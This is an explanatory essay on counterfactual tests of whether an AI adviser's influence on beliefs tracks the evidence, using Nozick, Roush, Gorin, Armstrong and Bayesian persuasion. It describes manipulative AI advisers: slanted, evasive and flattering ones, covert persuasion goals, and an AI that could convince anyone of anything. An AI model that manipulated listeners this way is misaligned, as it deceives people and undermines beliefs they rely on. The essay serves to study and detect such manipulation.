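# Truth-Tracking Counterfactual Tests for Legitimate AI Influence

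## What the test asks and the ideas behind it

A truth-tracking counterfactual test is a way of judging whether one party has influenced another's beliefs legitimately. It checks whether the resulting belief would have been different if the evidence had been different. Here, the influencer is an AI system that gives advice (the adviser), and the person whose belief the advice may change is the listener.

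A city official must decide whether to fund home visits for patients who have just left hospital. She asks an adviser whether the visits will reduce readmissions. The adviser describes a small randomised trial that found a benefit, answers her doubts, and leaves her confident that the policy will work. Now suppose the same trial had found no benefit. If she would then have come away doubtful, her belief depends on the trial's result, and the adviser has passed on what the trial showed. But if the adviser would have turned to an older study, or to a subgroup of patients who did well, and left her just as confident, the trial's result made no difference to her belief.

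The actual conversation could be word for word the same in both versions of the story. Every sentence in it may be true and relevant, so a reader of the transcript could find nothing wrong. The versions differ in what the adviser would have said in a situation that did not arise, which is why the test has to be counterfactual.

People want such a test partly because it still allows influence. An adviser that never changed anyone's mind would be useless, and a general rule against persuasion would forbid good teaching along with propaganda. The test also does not require proof of the adviser's intentions, which are hard to prove in a human and which an AI system may not have in any ordinary sense. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a criterion of this kind for AI systems. The underlying idea comes from older work in the theory of knowledge.

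### Nozick's two conditions

Becker and Black, in *The resilience of sensitivity*, find early versions of the idea in work by Fred Dretske (1971) and Alvin Goldman (1976). Robert Nozick gave it its best-known form in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). His question was what a true belief needs in order to count as knowledge, and his answer, which Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, presents in abridged form, was that the belief must be connected to the fact in such a way that the two would vary together. He spelled this out in two conditions. Write p for the proposition, B(p) for "the person believes p", ¬ for "not", and □→ for "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …". Then:

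- Sensitivity: ¬p □→ ¬B(p). If p were false, the person would not believe it.
- Adherence: p □→ B(p). If p were true in slightly different circumstances, the person would still believe it.

Nozick says that a true belief tracks the truth when it meets both conditions. On the usual reading, which Nozick uses as an illustration without committing himself to it, the conditions cover only situations close to the actual one. Sensitivity concerns the nearest situations in which p is false, and adherence concerns nearby situations in which p is true.

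The verdict can depend on which situations count as near. Nozick describes Henry, who drives through the countryside, sees a barn and believes it is one. If, unknown to Henry, the district is full of papier-mâché copies, he does not know that he is seeing a barn, because he might easily have seen a copy and believed the same thing. If the only copies are in another country, they do not count against him. In the official's case, too, much depends on how the home visits would have failed if they had, and on whether the trial would have detected the failure.

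Nozick preferred these conditions to a simpler causal one, which requires the fact that p to be part of what causes the belief. He notes, among other differences, that a fact can cause a belief even when a back-up cause would have produced the same belief without it. The belief then meets the causal condition but may not be sensitive. An adviser with a second argument in reserve is such a back-up cause. The favourable trial did convince the official, but the second argument would have convinced her without it.

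Nozick thinks a true belief can be sensitive without being knowledge. In one case, psychologists stimulate the brain of a person floating in a tank and make him believe that this is happening to him. His belief is true, and it is sensitive because nobody would be giving it to him if he were not in the tank. Yet he does not know where he is, because the psychologists could have given him any other belief, including that he was somewhere else, and he would have accepted it. The belief fails adherence, since there are close situations in which he is in the tank and they give him some other belief.

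Nozick takes a second, more realistic example from Gilbert Harman. A dictator is killed and the first editions report it. Later every newspaper and broadcaster falsely denies the story, and everyone who meets the denial either believes it or no longer knows what to think. One man happens to miss the denials and goes on believing the truth. Had he heard them, he would have stopped believing it, so his belief fails adherence too. Both cases matter for a persuasive adviser, because if it could have talked the official into either view of the home visits, whether she is right depends a good deal on which view it happened to press on her. Nozick's theory does not settle how close the other possibility is, however. He asks readers to rely on their intuitive grasp of such conditionals, but a person running a test has to decide the matter explicitly.

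Nozick also refined both conditions to hold fixed the method by which the person forms the belief. Otherwise, the comparison can change the method too. If the trial had failed, a newspaper might have reported the failure, and the official might never have consulted the adviser. Her belief would then have been different, but we would learn nothing about the adviser from that. In the useful comparison, she still consults the same adviser, and only what there is to report changes.

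### Roush's version in probabilities

Talk of the closest situations is hard to turn into measurement. Sherrilyn Roush, in her book *Tracking Truth* (2005), replaced Nozick's conditionals with conditional probabilities. The main source here is a review under the same title, Arló-Costa (2006), in *Tracking Truth*, which gives her conditions as follows, with s as a threshold that she sets at 0.95:

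- P(B(p) | p) > s. Given that p is true, the chance that the person believes it is high.
- P(¬B(p) | ¬p) > s. Given that p is false, the chance that the person does not believe it is high.

A person counts as believing p if, in a controlled betting situation with equal payoffs, she would stake at least 19 times as much on p as on its negation. If her bets are coherent, this means she assigns p a probability of at least 0.95.

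Replacing conditionals with probabilities can change the verdict. Suppose that if the home visits failed, there would be a 90% chance that they failed because patients did not open the door, which the trial would show, and a 10% chance that they failed because the benefit faded after two years, which the trial is too short to detect. Suppose too that the official would disbelieve in the visits if, and only if, the trial showed them failing. On Nozick's version, the verdict depends on which kind of failure is closer to what actually happened. On Roush's version, both kinds count in proportion to their probability, so the chance of disbelief given failure is 0.9, and the official falls just short of the threshold.

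Arló-Costa objects that the definition fails when the condition has probability zero, although he thinks a more sophisticated theory of probability can repair this. He also finds it unclear whose probabilities the definition uses. Using the believer's own would lead to incoherence, so he takes them to belong to an observer judging whether the believer knows. His deeper objection is that conditional probabilities and counterfactuals obey different logical laws, so replacing one with the other is "tantamount to a change of theme".

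That may be a serious charge against a theory of knowledge, but it has less force against a practical test, because a tester can combine the two. She can deliberately change the evidence, which creates the counterfactual situation, then repeat the comparison many times and count how often the belief changes. The probabilities are then observed rates. The test also doesn't depend on whether tracking is the right definition of knowledge. Weatherson (2006), in *Tracking the Evidence*, argued that Roush makes knowledge much too easy, because she counts as known both what a person tracks and whatever those tracked beliefs entail. Someone who accepts this objection can still want advice to produce beliefs that vary with the facts.

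### From knowledge to influence

Nozick and Roush asked about the state of the believer. Philosophers of manipulation, above all Moti Gorin, shifted the focus to judging the influencer. Gorin describes manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). He adds that this failure need not involve bypassing or subverting anyone's rationality.

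That addition sets him against two better-known views. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend the view that manipulation is hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The other view is that manipulation gets around a person's capacity to reason or damages it. An adviser that openly argues for one side, using sound arguments that the listener fully understands, would not count as manipulative under either view.

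*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin 2014) describes a case of this kind. A presidential candidate named Green cares only about global warming and knows that she cannot win on it. She asks polling experts which positions are popular, adopts them, and argues for them persuasively. After she wins, she pursues her unpopular climate policies. Gorin stipulates that the popular positions are objectively correct, so the voters she persuades have good reasons for what they do and act on those reasons. He still thinks that she manipulated them, and the counterfactual shows why. If one of the popular policies had been bad, Green would have argued for it just as energetically, because she chose those positions only for their popularity. Her arguments matched the merits of the policies by luck, much as the belief of the man in the tank matched his surroundings only because the operators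 let it.

Gorin explains manipulation by the manipulator's motives. He says manipulators care whether a reason will work, not whether it justifies anything, and they will use good reasons when those are effective. The counterfactual test ignores motive and looks only at how the influence would have varied. One of several counterexamples to the test comes from another of Gorin's cases, in which a man plans to tell an enormous lie in two months and prepares by giving his victim only sensible advice and sound arguments, so that she will trust him. Gorin counts the advice itself as manipulative. But the beliefs it produces may track the evidence very well, because the plan requires the man to be reliable during the preparation, so the test could pass them.

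This departure makes the test usable where talk of motives is doubtful. Michael Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* makes part of the same departure, holding that manipulators need not intend any failure of reasoning and are merely negligent about whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. But negligence is still a fact about how the influencer chose its means, so establishing it for a language model would require knowing something about how the model came to select one argument over another.

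The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of which reasons matter in any reasons-tracking account. Reasons can be objective or subjective, moral or prudential, and an influence might track some but not others. For a test of influence on belief, the only relevant reasons are those that bear on whether the belief is true. That still leaves open whether the belief should track the truth itself or the evidence for it.

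### Had the truth been different, or the evidence?

Applied to the official, Nozick's and Roush's conditions require that she would not have believed the home visits worked if in fact they did not. The test of influence normally requires instead that she would not have believed this, or would have believed it less firmly, if the evidence had pointed the other way.

Someone can respond well to the evidence and still fail to track the truth, because evidence can mislead. Suppose that a trial of this size finds a benefit 90 per cent of the time when a programme works and 30 per cent of the time when it does not. Suppose also that the official is an ideal listener with an honest adviser, and that she believes the visits work exactly when the trial finds a benefit. Her chance of believing this if the visits work is then 0.9, and her chance of not believing it if they do not work is 0.7. Both figures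 are below Roush's threshold of 0.95. It would be odd to blame the adviser, since it reported the trial faithfully and the trial was small. A test of influence should pick out faults in how the adviser handled the evidence, but a comparison that varies the truth mixes those faults with faults in the evidence.

Varying the evidence is also more practical than varying the truth. A tester can give the adviser a different trial report, but she cannot change whether the home visits work, and very often she does not know whether they do. On some questions, nobody could vary the truth even in thought; the standard example is necessary moral truths.

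"Evidence" here has to mean the material that bears on the question, such as the trial data, and not whatever the adviser chose to tell the listener. If the adviser's own words counted as evidence, an adviser could lie to a listener who believes everything she hears and still pass the test, because her beliefs would respond perfectly to what she was told.

### Credence and updating

So far belief has been something the official either has or lacks. Most advice leaves people more or less sure, and the natural measure is a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Bayesian updating is the standard rule for how a credence should respond to evidence. With h for the hypothesis and e for the evidence, the new credence in h is

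P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / [P(e | h) × P(h) + P(e | ¬h) × P(¬h)].

Suppose the official starts with a credence of 0.5 that the visits work, and the trial has the error rates given above. If the trial finds a benefit, her credence should rise to (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. If it finds none, a result with a probability of 0.1 for a programme that works and 0.7 for one that does not, her credence should fall to 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125. The difference between the two credences, 0.625, is the warranted change, which is how far her credence should move when the evidence is swapped.

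By the same arithmetic, she cannot expect an adviser that reports the trial faithfully to push her in one direction. Before anyone reads the result, she should think it 60 per cent likely that the trial found a benefit, which would put her credence at 0.75, and 40 per cent likely that it did not, which would put it at 0.125. Her expected credence is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, which is where she started. If a conversation with the adviser would raise her credence whatever the trial had found, at least part of the rise cannot have come from the trial.

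Credences also reveal failures that a yes-or-no question would miss. One adviser might leave her at 0.9 whichever way the trial had gone, which is a plain failure. Another might leave her at 0.75 after a favourable trial and at 0.6 after an unfavourable one. The second adviser literally passes, because her belief would have been different had the evidence been different, but her credence differs by only 0.15 between the two outcomes, when a difference of 0.625 was warranted. The 0.625 depends on the rates of 90 and 30 per cent, and two careful readers of the trial could disagree about both.

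## Writing the test down: what varies, what stays fixed, how to score it

If the official's belief ends at 0.75 after a favourable trial and at 0.6 after an unfavourable one, most of the trial's information was lost between the trial report and her belief. To find out where it was lost, and whether the adviser's aim shaped her belief instead, a tester has to list the steps from the evidence to her belief and decide which ones to change.

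### From the evidence to the listener's belief

The trial's result reaches the official through the adviser in three steps. The adviser forms a view of the result, it composes a message, and the official changes her credence in response. If she has read the trial herself, the result can also affect her belief directly. The adviser's aim usually affects the second step, when it chooses what to say.

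- trial result → adviser's view → message → official's credence
- adviser's aim → message
- trial result → official's own reading → official's credence

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses diagrams of this kind to analyse AI systems. In one example, a recommender's posts change a user's opinion, which then affects what the user clicks on. To change one thing in such a diagram, an intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and cuts it off from its usual causes. Everything that does not depend on that variable stays as it was. In the official's case, the tester gives the adviser a trial report with the result altered, whatever the real trial found.

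The route through the adviser can break in several places. The adviser might miss the result because it relies on older studies or misreads a table. Its view of the home visits and its message would then be the same however the trial came out, even if it aimed only to inform her. A tester can look for this by asking the adviser, outside the conversation and under each version of the trial, how likely it thinks it is that the visits work.

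Or the adviser's own probability might fall from 0.75 to 0.125, as it should, while it keeps recommending the visits as warmly as before. This break is between the adviser's view and its message, and it resembles the fault Gorin found in the candidate who argued only for popular policies. Comparing the messages under the two trial results may expose it.

Even if the message changes as it should, the official might not be responding to what changed. She might skim the figures and go by the adviser's confident tone. One check is to remove the evidence from the message and measure how persuasive it still is. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, included a version in which the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. That version reduced belief by about 7 points less than the ordinary one. The facts therefore probably accounted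 for much of the persuasion, although the comparison does not show whether listeners would have noticed if those facts had been wrong.

The official's own reading raises a different difficulty. Her belief can follow the evidence without the adviser's help, so an adviser that gives the same sales pitch either way might appear to pass because she corrects for it herself. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives a medical example of two routes that work against each other. A contraceptive pill is suspected of causing thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancies, which encourage thrombosis. The pill's total effect does not show its effect along either route.

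Pearl calls the part of an effect that travels through an intermediate step the indirect effect. He notes that it can't be isolated by holding variables constant, because holding no variable constant would block the direct route. He illustrates his solution with a drug whose side effects lead patients to take aspirin. To find the part of the drug's effect that comes through the aspirin, a researcher would withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as he would have taken if treated.

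For the official, this would mean leaving her own copy of the trial at "no benefit" and giving the adviser a copy that reports a benefit. Suppose her credence is 0.20 when both copies report no benefit, 0.70 when both report a benefit, and 0.30 when only the adviser's does. The total effect is 0.50, of which 0.10 comes through the adviser. In medicine this is hard to measure, because nobody knows what an untreated patient would have taken under treatment. With an AI adviser, the tester can supply the other report. The mixed condition is artificial, however, because the official and the adviser would be citing different results to each other. It is often simpler to keep the trial from the official so that the adviser is her only source, but this makes her more dependent on the adviser than she would normally be.

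### The evidence swap, the aim swap and the pass rule

Let C(e, a) be the official's credence that the visits work, after she has talked to the adviser, when the evidence is e and the adviser's aim is a. Let e1 be a trial that found a benefit and e0 one that found none. Let a1 be the aim of getting the visits funded and a0 the aim of getting them rejected. An evidence swap changes e and holds a fixed. An aim swap changes a and holds e fixed. Each has its own measure:

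- Evidence effect: C(e1, a) − C(e0, a)
- Aim effect: C(e, a1) − C(e, a0)

An adviser passes if the evidence effect is close to the warranted change and the aim effect is close to zero. For the official's trial the warranted change is 0.625, though it is a separate question who is entitled to set that figure.

The aim swap resembles a test from employment law. Pearl quotes an American court, which held that the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have done the same had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". The aim swap applies this test to the adviser's aim, which might be an instruction from the company that runs the adviser or a disposition acquired in training. Instructions are much easier to swap than dispositions.

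Neither half of the rule is enough alone, as three invented advisers show.

| Adviser | C(e1, a1) | C(e0, a1) | C(e1, a0) | C(e0, a0) | Evidence effect | Aim effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Evasive | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Slanted | 0.85 | 0.225 | 0.65 | 0.025 | 0.625 | 0.20 |

The evasive adviser never commits itself, so its aim doesn't affect the official, but the trial doesn't either. The slanted adviser would pass a test that swapped only the evidence, because it conveys the whole difference between a good trial and a bad one, but it also adds or subtracts 0.10 to suit its aim.

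The evidence effect can also be too large. An adviser that leaves the official at 0.95 after a favourable trial and 0.05 after an unfavourable one has an evidence effect of 0.90, so it has oversold a small trial in both directions.

The tester needs to run an aim swap on both favourable and unfavourable evidence, because the aim effect can differ between them. For example, one adviser might be set to promote the visits while another has no stake in them. If the trial found a benefit, both report it faithfully, the official ends at 0.75 with either, and the aim effect is zero. If the trial found no benefit, the promoter doesn't mention the result and leaves the official at 0.5, whereas the disinterested adviser would have left her at 0.125, so the aim effect is 0.375. A tester who ran the swap only on the favourable trial would miss this effect.

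Even then, the rule cannot detect an error that shifts every credence by the same amount, because it uses only the differences between credences. An adviser could leave the official at 0.85 and 0.225 whatever aim anyone gives it. Its evidence effect would be 0.625 and its aim effect zero, yet her credence would be 0.10 too high each time. Checking each credence against the standard as well, here 0.75 and 0.125, would reveal the error. But this relies more on the standard, which must now supply the right starting credence as well as the right amount of movement.

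### Would the belief have flipped, or only moved?

The simplest way to score a swap is to ask whether it would have changed the official's mind, which requires a threshold above which she counts as believing that the visits work. The adviser that leaves her at 0.75 or 0.6 fails the evidence swap if the threshold is 0.5, because she believes the visits work either way. It passes if the threshold is 0.7, because her belief flips. The graded score is 0.15 in both cases. A threshold of 0.5 also misses a large fall from 0.95 to 0.55 but counts a fall from 0.51 to 0.49, which means very little.

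Everitt and colleagues give a formal yes-or-no definition for the earlier links in the chain. An AI system's way of choosing "responds" to a variable if at least one intervention on that variable, in at least one set of background circumstances, would change what the system does. This suits their purpose of finding out what could influence a system at all. It would be far too lenient as a pass mark for advice, because an adviser that changed a single word of its message in a single case would count as responding to the evidence.

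The choice of score can affect a test's verdict. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) scored the same conversations by how far people's confidence moved and by whether they adopted the assistant's answer. One comparison tested whether an AI assistant that had been right in all four earlier conversations would persuade people more than one that had been right in half of them. People's confidence moved an estimated 14 points further towards the more reliable assistant's answer, a statistically significant difference. More people also adopted its answer, but that difference was not significant. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a yes-or-no score discards how far each person moved and, with 84 people in the comparison, may have been too coarse to settle the question.

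Jones and colleagues also had to allow for people who would have switched anyway. If a person's confidence in her first answer is c, on a scale from 0 to 1, they put her probability of switching by chance at (1 − c)/2. This ranges from zero for someone who is certain to one half for someone who has no idea. In the conversations used for their main tests, people started out so unsure that this baseline averaged 40 per cent. A raw switching rate of 60 per cent would then be only 20 points above chance.

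*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100 and scored changes with two yes-or-no measures. People who began on the opposite side from the AI's goal could "flip" by crossing 50, while those who began neutral or on the AI's side could only "strengthen" their belief. In conversations about investment, an AI explicitly told to use manipulative techniques strengthened more people's beliefs than an AI given only a covert goal, but did not flip significantly more. Someone who falls from 90 to 52 under pressure does not count as having flipped, although the AI has argued away most of her conviction.

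For the official, the sensible threshold is the credence at which she would fund the visits, if she can name one, because crossing it would change policy. But a tester who reports only whether she crossed it will miss an adviser that moves her most of the way and leaves the next one to move her the rest. It is better to record the credences themselves and calculate both scores from them.

### Armstrong's criterion

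Stuart Armstrong's proposal is about how large an aim effect could get. It comes from the comments on his short post *Hacking humans* (2017), which separated three things people mean by an AI hacking a person. The AI might get her to perform a particular action, change her values, or overwhelm her independence altogether. A reader called Dagon asked whether an AI was so different from a very charismatic human. Armstrong answered that people often judge methods of persuasion by how well they work. They accept a quiet, rational chat for twenty minutes, but they regard keeping someone awake for twenty days and repeating the same thing to them as brainwashing. He saw a risk that an AI could change people the way the worse methods do while using only methods that people regard as safe.

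Dagon then asked when such influence would be bad. Armstrong gave what he called a formal answer. Suppose an AI operates under certain conditions, such as a time limit, a rule that it communicates only in text, or a ban on false statements. If it can still convince any human of any belief, those conditions do not constrain its power enough, and the process is "unlikely to be truth-tracking".

This is an aim swap in its strongest form. The trial result stays fixed while the adviser's aim changes. If the adviser aims to convince the official that the visits work, it succeeds by assumption, and her credence ends at, say, 0.9 or higher. If it aims to convince her that they do not work, her credence ends at 0.1 or lower. The aim effect is at least 0.8 on the same evidence, and Armstrong's condition requires the same for every listener and every proposition. Her belief can end at either extreme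 on the same trial result, so the trial does not determine it, and she will be right only if the adviser happens to aim at the truth.

The word "unlikely" leaves room for an adviser that could convince anyone of anything but argues only for what the evidence supports. Its evidence effect might then be exactly right. The official would be like Nozick's man in the tank, whose true belief depended on what the operators chose to give him. The conditions fail Armstrong's criterion because they would not protect the official if the adviser had a worse aim.

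Armstrong added that safeguards are inadequate if his condition is met, but can also be inadequate if it isn't. An adviser that could talk only half of all listeners into anything, or could do so only on medical questions, would not meet the condition, but its listeners might still need much better protection. A well-known example from economics goes further, with a persuader who cannot lie or conceal anything and a perfectly rational listener.

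### The prosecutor who reports everything

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3, and the judge convicts if her estimate reaches 0.5. The prosecutor designs the inquiry, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report its full outcome. The judge knows how he designed the inquiry and why.

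With no inquiry she acquits everyone, since 0.3 is below 0.5. With a perfect inquiry she convicts exactly the 30 per cent who are guilty. The prosecutor can do better with an inquiry that always reports "guilty" when the defendant is guilty and sometimes does so when he is innocent. Let q be the probability of a "guilty" report for an innocent defendant. By Bayes' rule, the judge's credence after such a report is

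0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

This is at least 0.5 as long as 0.7q is no more than 0.3, so the prosecutor can raise q as far as 3/7. The inquiry then reports "guilty" for all the guilty defendants (30 per cent of the total) and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones (another 30 per cent). After a "guilty" report, the judge's credence in guilt is exactly 0.5, and she convicts. After any other report it is 0, and she acquits. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that 70 per cent are innocent.

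To run the two swaps on this case, we need to decide what counts as evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that one can read the underlying state as the outcome of the most informative inquiry available. On that reading, changing a defendant from innocent to guilty is an evidence swap. The aim swap replaces the prosecutor with a defender who wants an acquittal. Since the judge acquits by default, the defender has nothing to gain from an inquiry and commissions none.

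| Inquiry | Conviction rate, guilty | Conviction rate, innocent | Evidence effect on conviction | Conviction rate, all | Judge's average credence in guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor's | 1 | 3/7 | 4/7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Full disclosure | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| None (defender's choice) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The evidence effect under the prosecutor is 4/7, or about 0.57, so the judge's verdicts partly track guilt. The aim effect on conviction is 0.6, because the conviction rate changes from 0 to 60 per cent depending on who controls the inquiry. The prosecutor's inquiry doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. With no inquiry, the judge is right about the 70 per cent who are innocent. With the prosecutor's inquiry, she is right about the 30 per cent who are guilty and the 40 per cent whom the inquiry clears, which is also 70 per cent.

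The prosecutor does not meet Armstrong's condition. He cannot raise the judge's credence above 0.5 in any case without losing some convictions, and Bayes' rule fixes her average credence at 0.3 whatever he does. He only needs her credence to reach the threshold as often as possible. Knowing his purpose does not help her. *Just the Facts* likewise reports, in a single clause, no detectable weakening of the AI's effect on real listeners when they knew in advance that it would try to persuade them.

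In the last column of the table, the judge's average credence is the same under every inquiry, so a tester who used graded scores and averaged over all defendants would find an aim effect of zero. She can avoid this error by applying the formula as written, with the evidence held fixed. For guilty defendants, the judge's credence is 0.5 under the prosecutor and 0.3 under the defender, an aim effect of 0.2. For innocent defendants, the judge's average credence is 3/7 × 0.5, or about 0.21, under the prosecutor and 0.3 under the defender, an aim effect of about −0.09. The two effects cancel only when the tester pools them in proportion to how common guilt and innocence are.

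A tester could also go wrong by taking the prosecutor's report as the evidence. A "guilty" report moves the judge's credence in guilt to 0.5 and a "not guilty" report moves it to 0, exactly as Bayes' rule warrants. A defender who held the same inquiry would have had to hand over the same report, and the judge would have reached the same credence. The prosecutor would therefore pass both swaps, even though his aim had already influenced the choice of inquiry, which this comparison leaves out. An AI adviser that searches the literature for the official is in a similar position. If the tester gives it one finished trial report, she will learn whether it describes that report fairly, but not whether its aim affects which studies it looks for.

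Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, with such a listener, a sender who must report truthfully gains at least as much as he could under any other communication rules, including rules that let him send any message he likes. This limit assumes that the listener always updates correctly, so the aim effect could be larger for people who do not.

### What the tester has to fix in advance

Each of these verdicts depended on a choice the tester could have made differently. She should make those choices before she sees any results, because otherwise she can keep adjusting them until the adviser passes.

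The tester must choose which proposition to test. "Home visits reduce readmissions within a year" has a fairly definite meaning, while "home visits are worth funding" also depends on cost and on what else the city needs. If the adviser can predict which question the tester will ask, it might leave the official accurate on that question and misled on related ones. Armstrong's companion post, *Humans as a truth channel*, suggests a way round this. One AI explains a subject to a person, and a second AI then asks her one yes-or-no question, drawn at random from a large collection. Both AIs are graded on whether she answers correctly. Since the first AI cannot predict the question, its best policy is to give her a good general understanding. Armstrong says in the comments on *Hacking humans* that this setup is still vulnerable to an AI that overwhelms a person's independence.

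The tester must also decide how far to change the evidence, and several sizes of change are better than one. Reversing the result of the official's trial warrants a large change in credence. But if the trial found a benefit 60 per cent of the time when a programme works and 50 per cent of the time when it does not, a favourable result would warrant a credence of about 0.55 and an unfavourable one about 0.44, a difference of only 0.10. An adviser that ignored so weak a trial would be hard to tell from one that reported it properly. Responses to larger changes are easier to measure, but an adviser might acknowledge evidence that flatly contradicts its case and still bury evidence that modestly weakens it.

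In both versions, the tester keeps the adviser, its instructions and the time allowed the same, along with the official's other sources and starting credence. The message has to be free to vary, because scripting it would block the route the tester is trying to measure. Nobody can hear the same advice for the first time twice, so the tester has to assign different listeners at random to each version and compare averages. These averages can hide opposite effects. If swapping the aim raises half the listeners' credences by 0.3 and lowers the other half's by 0.3, the average aim effect is zero even though every listener's belief depended on the aim.

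A related choice is what to compare the adviser with. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read cards that were themselves slanted towards one option. The results therefore show the effect of a conversation with the AI compared with reading slanted cards, which may be smaller than its effect compared with no information at all.

The timing of the measurement matters because the two effects may fade at different rates. Straight after the conversation, the official may remember the adviser's enthusiasm better than its figures. By the time the council votes, a month later, she may have checked the trial or forgotten it. The tester should measure the belief when it will be used, and decide whether the official can still consult the adviser then. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) raises a similar problem about chatbots that correct false beliefs,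 since the improvement may come from relying on the chatbot rather than from any skill the person keeps.

The last choice is the tolerance, meaning how close the aim effect must be to zero and how close the evidence effect must be to the warranted change. It is a common mistake to conclude that there is no aim effect because the test didn't find a statistically significant one. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains why this is wrong. Instead, the researcher should set upper and lower bounds in advance, based on the smallest effect that would matter, and then test whether the data rule out effects outside them.

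Suppose the tester will tolerate an aim effect of up to 0.05 in either direction. With 35 listeners in each group, and credences that typically vary by about 0.25 between people, she might estimate an aim effect of 0.03 with a 90 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.13. The adviser would not pass, even though the estimate is not significantly different from zero, because the interval includes effects more than twice the limit. With 1,250 listeners in each group, the same estimate would have an interval from about 0.01 to just under 0.05. The adviser would then pass, because the whole interval is within the limit, even though the effect is significantly different from zero.

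*Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical procedure could have shown that the effect was exactly zero. Its example of a sensible bound comes from back pain treatment, where patients start to feel "slightly better" at a difference of about 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale. For the official, the natural bound is the smallest shift in credence that could change whether she funds the visits. If she is already close to her threshold, that shift may be very small, and the test will need a great many listeners.

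## Cases the test judges wrongly

An adviser can satisfy the pass rule, even with every tolerance fixed in advance, and still have changed the official's mind in a way most people would object to. An adviser that did nothing wrong can also fail. Most of the cases below use the official's single trial, so a pass means an evidence effect near 0.625 and an aim effect near zero.

### Influence that passes when it should not

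Suppose an adviser reads the trial correctly and works out that the official's credence should be 0.75. It produces that credence in her directly, without telling her about the trial, perhaps by flashing images too briefly for her to notice. (Probably no such technique exists.) Had the trial found no benefit, it would have produced 0.125 in the same way. The evidence effect is exactly right, and the aim effect is zero, provided that the adviser implants only what the evidence supports and ignores instructions to do otherwise. Yet the official could not tell a colleague why she believed in the visits. An implanter that somehow knew whether the visits worked, and implanted only true beliefs, would also meet Nozick's and Roush's conditions.

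Unlike the psychologists in Nozick's tank case, the implanter has a fixed policy, so it could not easily have given the official a different belief on the same evidence. A tester could change the policy by retraining the adviser to implant falsehoods, and the aim effect would then be enormous. But patients who trust an honest doctor would also believe many falsehoods if she started lying, so a large effect here does not distinguish implanting beliefs from earning trust.

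Some philosophers would say the official ends up knowing that the visits work. Grundmann (2021), in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, argues that influence through non-rational mechanisms can produce justified belief and even knowledge, given certain views of justification and knowledge. He has in mind people who do not respond to evidence and whom someone else steers towards the truth. One could defend this by counting the influencer as part of the process that forms the belief, since the official and a reliable implanter together make a reliable system. That may be right about knowledge, but it doesn't settle whether the influence was legitimate, just as curing a patient doesn't settle whether the patient agreed to the operation.

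Flattery is a milder case. The adviser reports the trial and adds that an official of her unusual judgement will see its importance. Suppose she under-reacts to figures and, without the compliment, would end at 0.60 after a favourable trial and 0.35 after an unfavourable one. The flattery always pushes her in the direction of the evidence, so she ends at 0.75 and 0.125 instead. The rule then passes the flatterer and fails an adviser that gave her the same figures plainly, even though her good judgement is no reason to think that home visits work.

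Fear is harder to judge. In one of Gorin's cases, politicians frighten the public before proposing a security bill, and frightened citizens give too much weight to anything that seems to protect them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that graphic warnings about smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell smokers nothing new. The rule would catch a frightening account of patients alone at home if it pushed the official to 0.95, because the evidence effect would be too large, but not if it pushed the official only to 0.75.

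Suppose the official consults an oracle, a system that answers questions without giving reasons. It has read the trial and tells her "75 per cent", and she adopts the figure because the oracle has an excellent record. She passes both swaps but understands nothing about home visits. People disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

The last case that the test wrongly passes varies Gorin's example of Green, a candidate who gave voters good arguments only because they would win votes. She fails the evidence swap with ordinary voters, because they can be won over to bad policies too. But suppose the voters are fully informed and recognize every bad argument, so that only good policies are popular and only sound arguments win votes. Their beliefs follow the evidence, and she would not succeed with a different aim, so she passes. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, imagines a political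 trickster who discovers that voters are like this and changes his tactics accordingly. Klenk is inclined to say that the trickster would still be acting manipulatively, because he would care only about what works.

### Sound beliefs that seem to fail

Suppose ten independent trials, each with the same error rates as the official's, all found a benefit. An ideal listener who started with a probability of 0.5 that the benefit was real would end at 0.99998. If one trial had gone the other way, she would end at 0.9996. No single reversal would change her mind, so the adviser fails a yes-or-no test even though her belief is very strongly supported. Three reversals would leave her at 0.86, and a fourth would take her below 0.5, to 0.23.

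The graded rule avoids this mistake, because the warranted change for one reversal is only about 0.0003. But it would also pass an adviser that never opened the trials and simply talked the official into certainty. To distinguish this adviser from one that used the trials, the tester has to reverse four or five trials at once. The tester should also check whether the trials are independent. If all ten took their readmission figures from the same database, learning that the database was faulty should change the official's belief substantially, even though it is a single change.

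The same reasoning applies to an adviser that keeps a second argument in reserve. When the first argument fails, switching to the second is evasive only if the second does not justify the remaining confidence.

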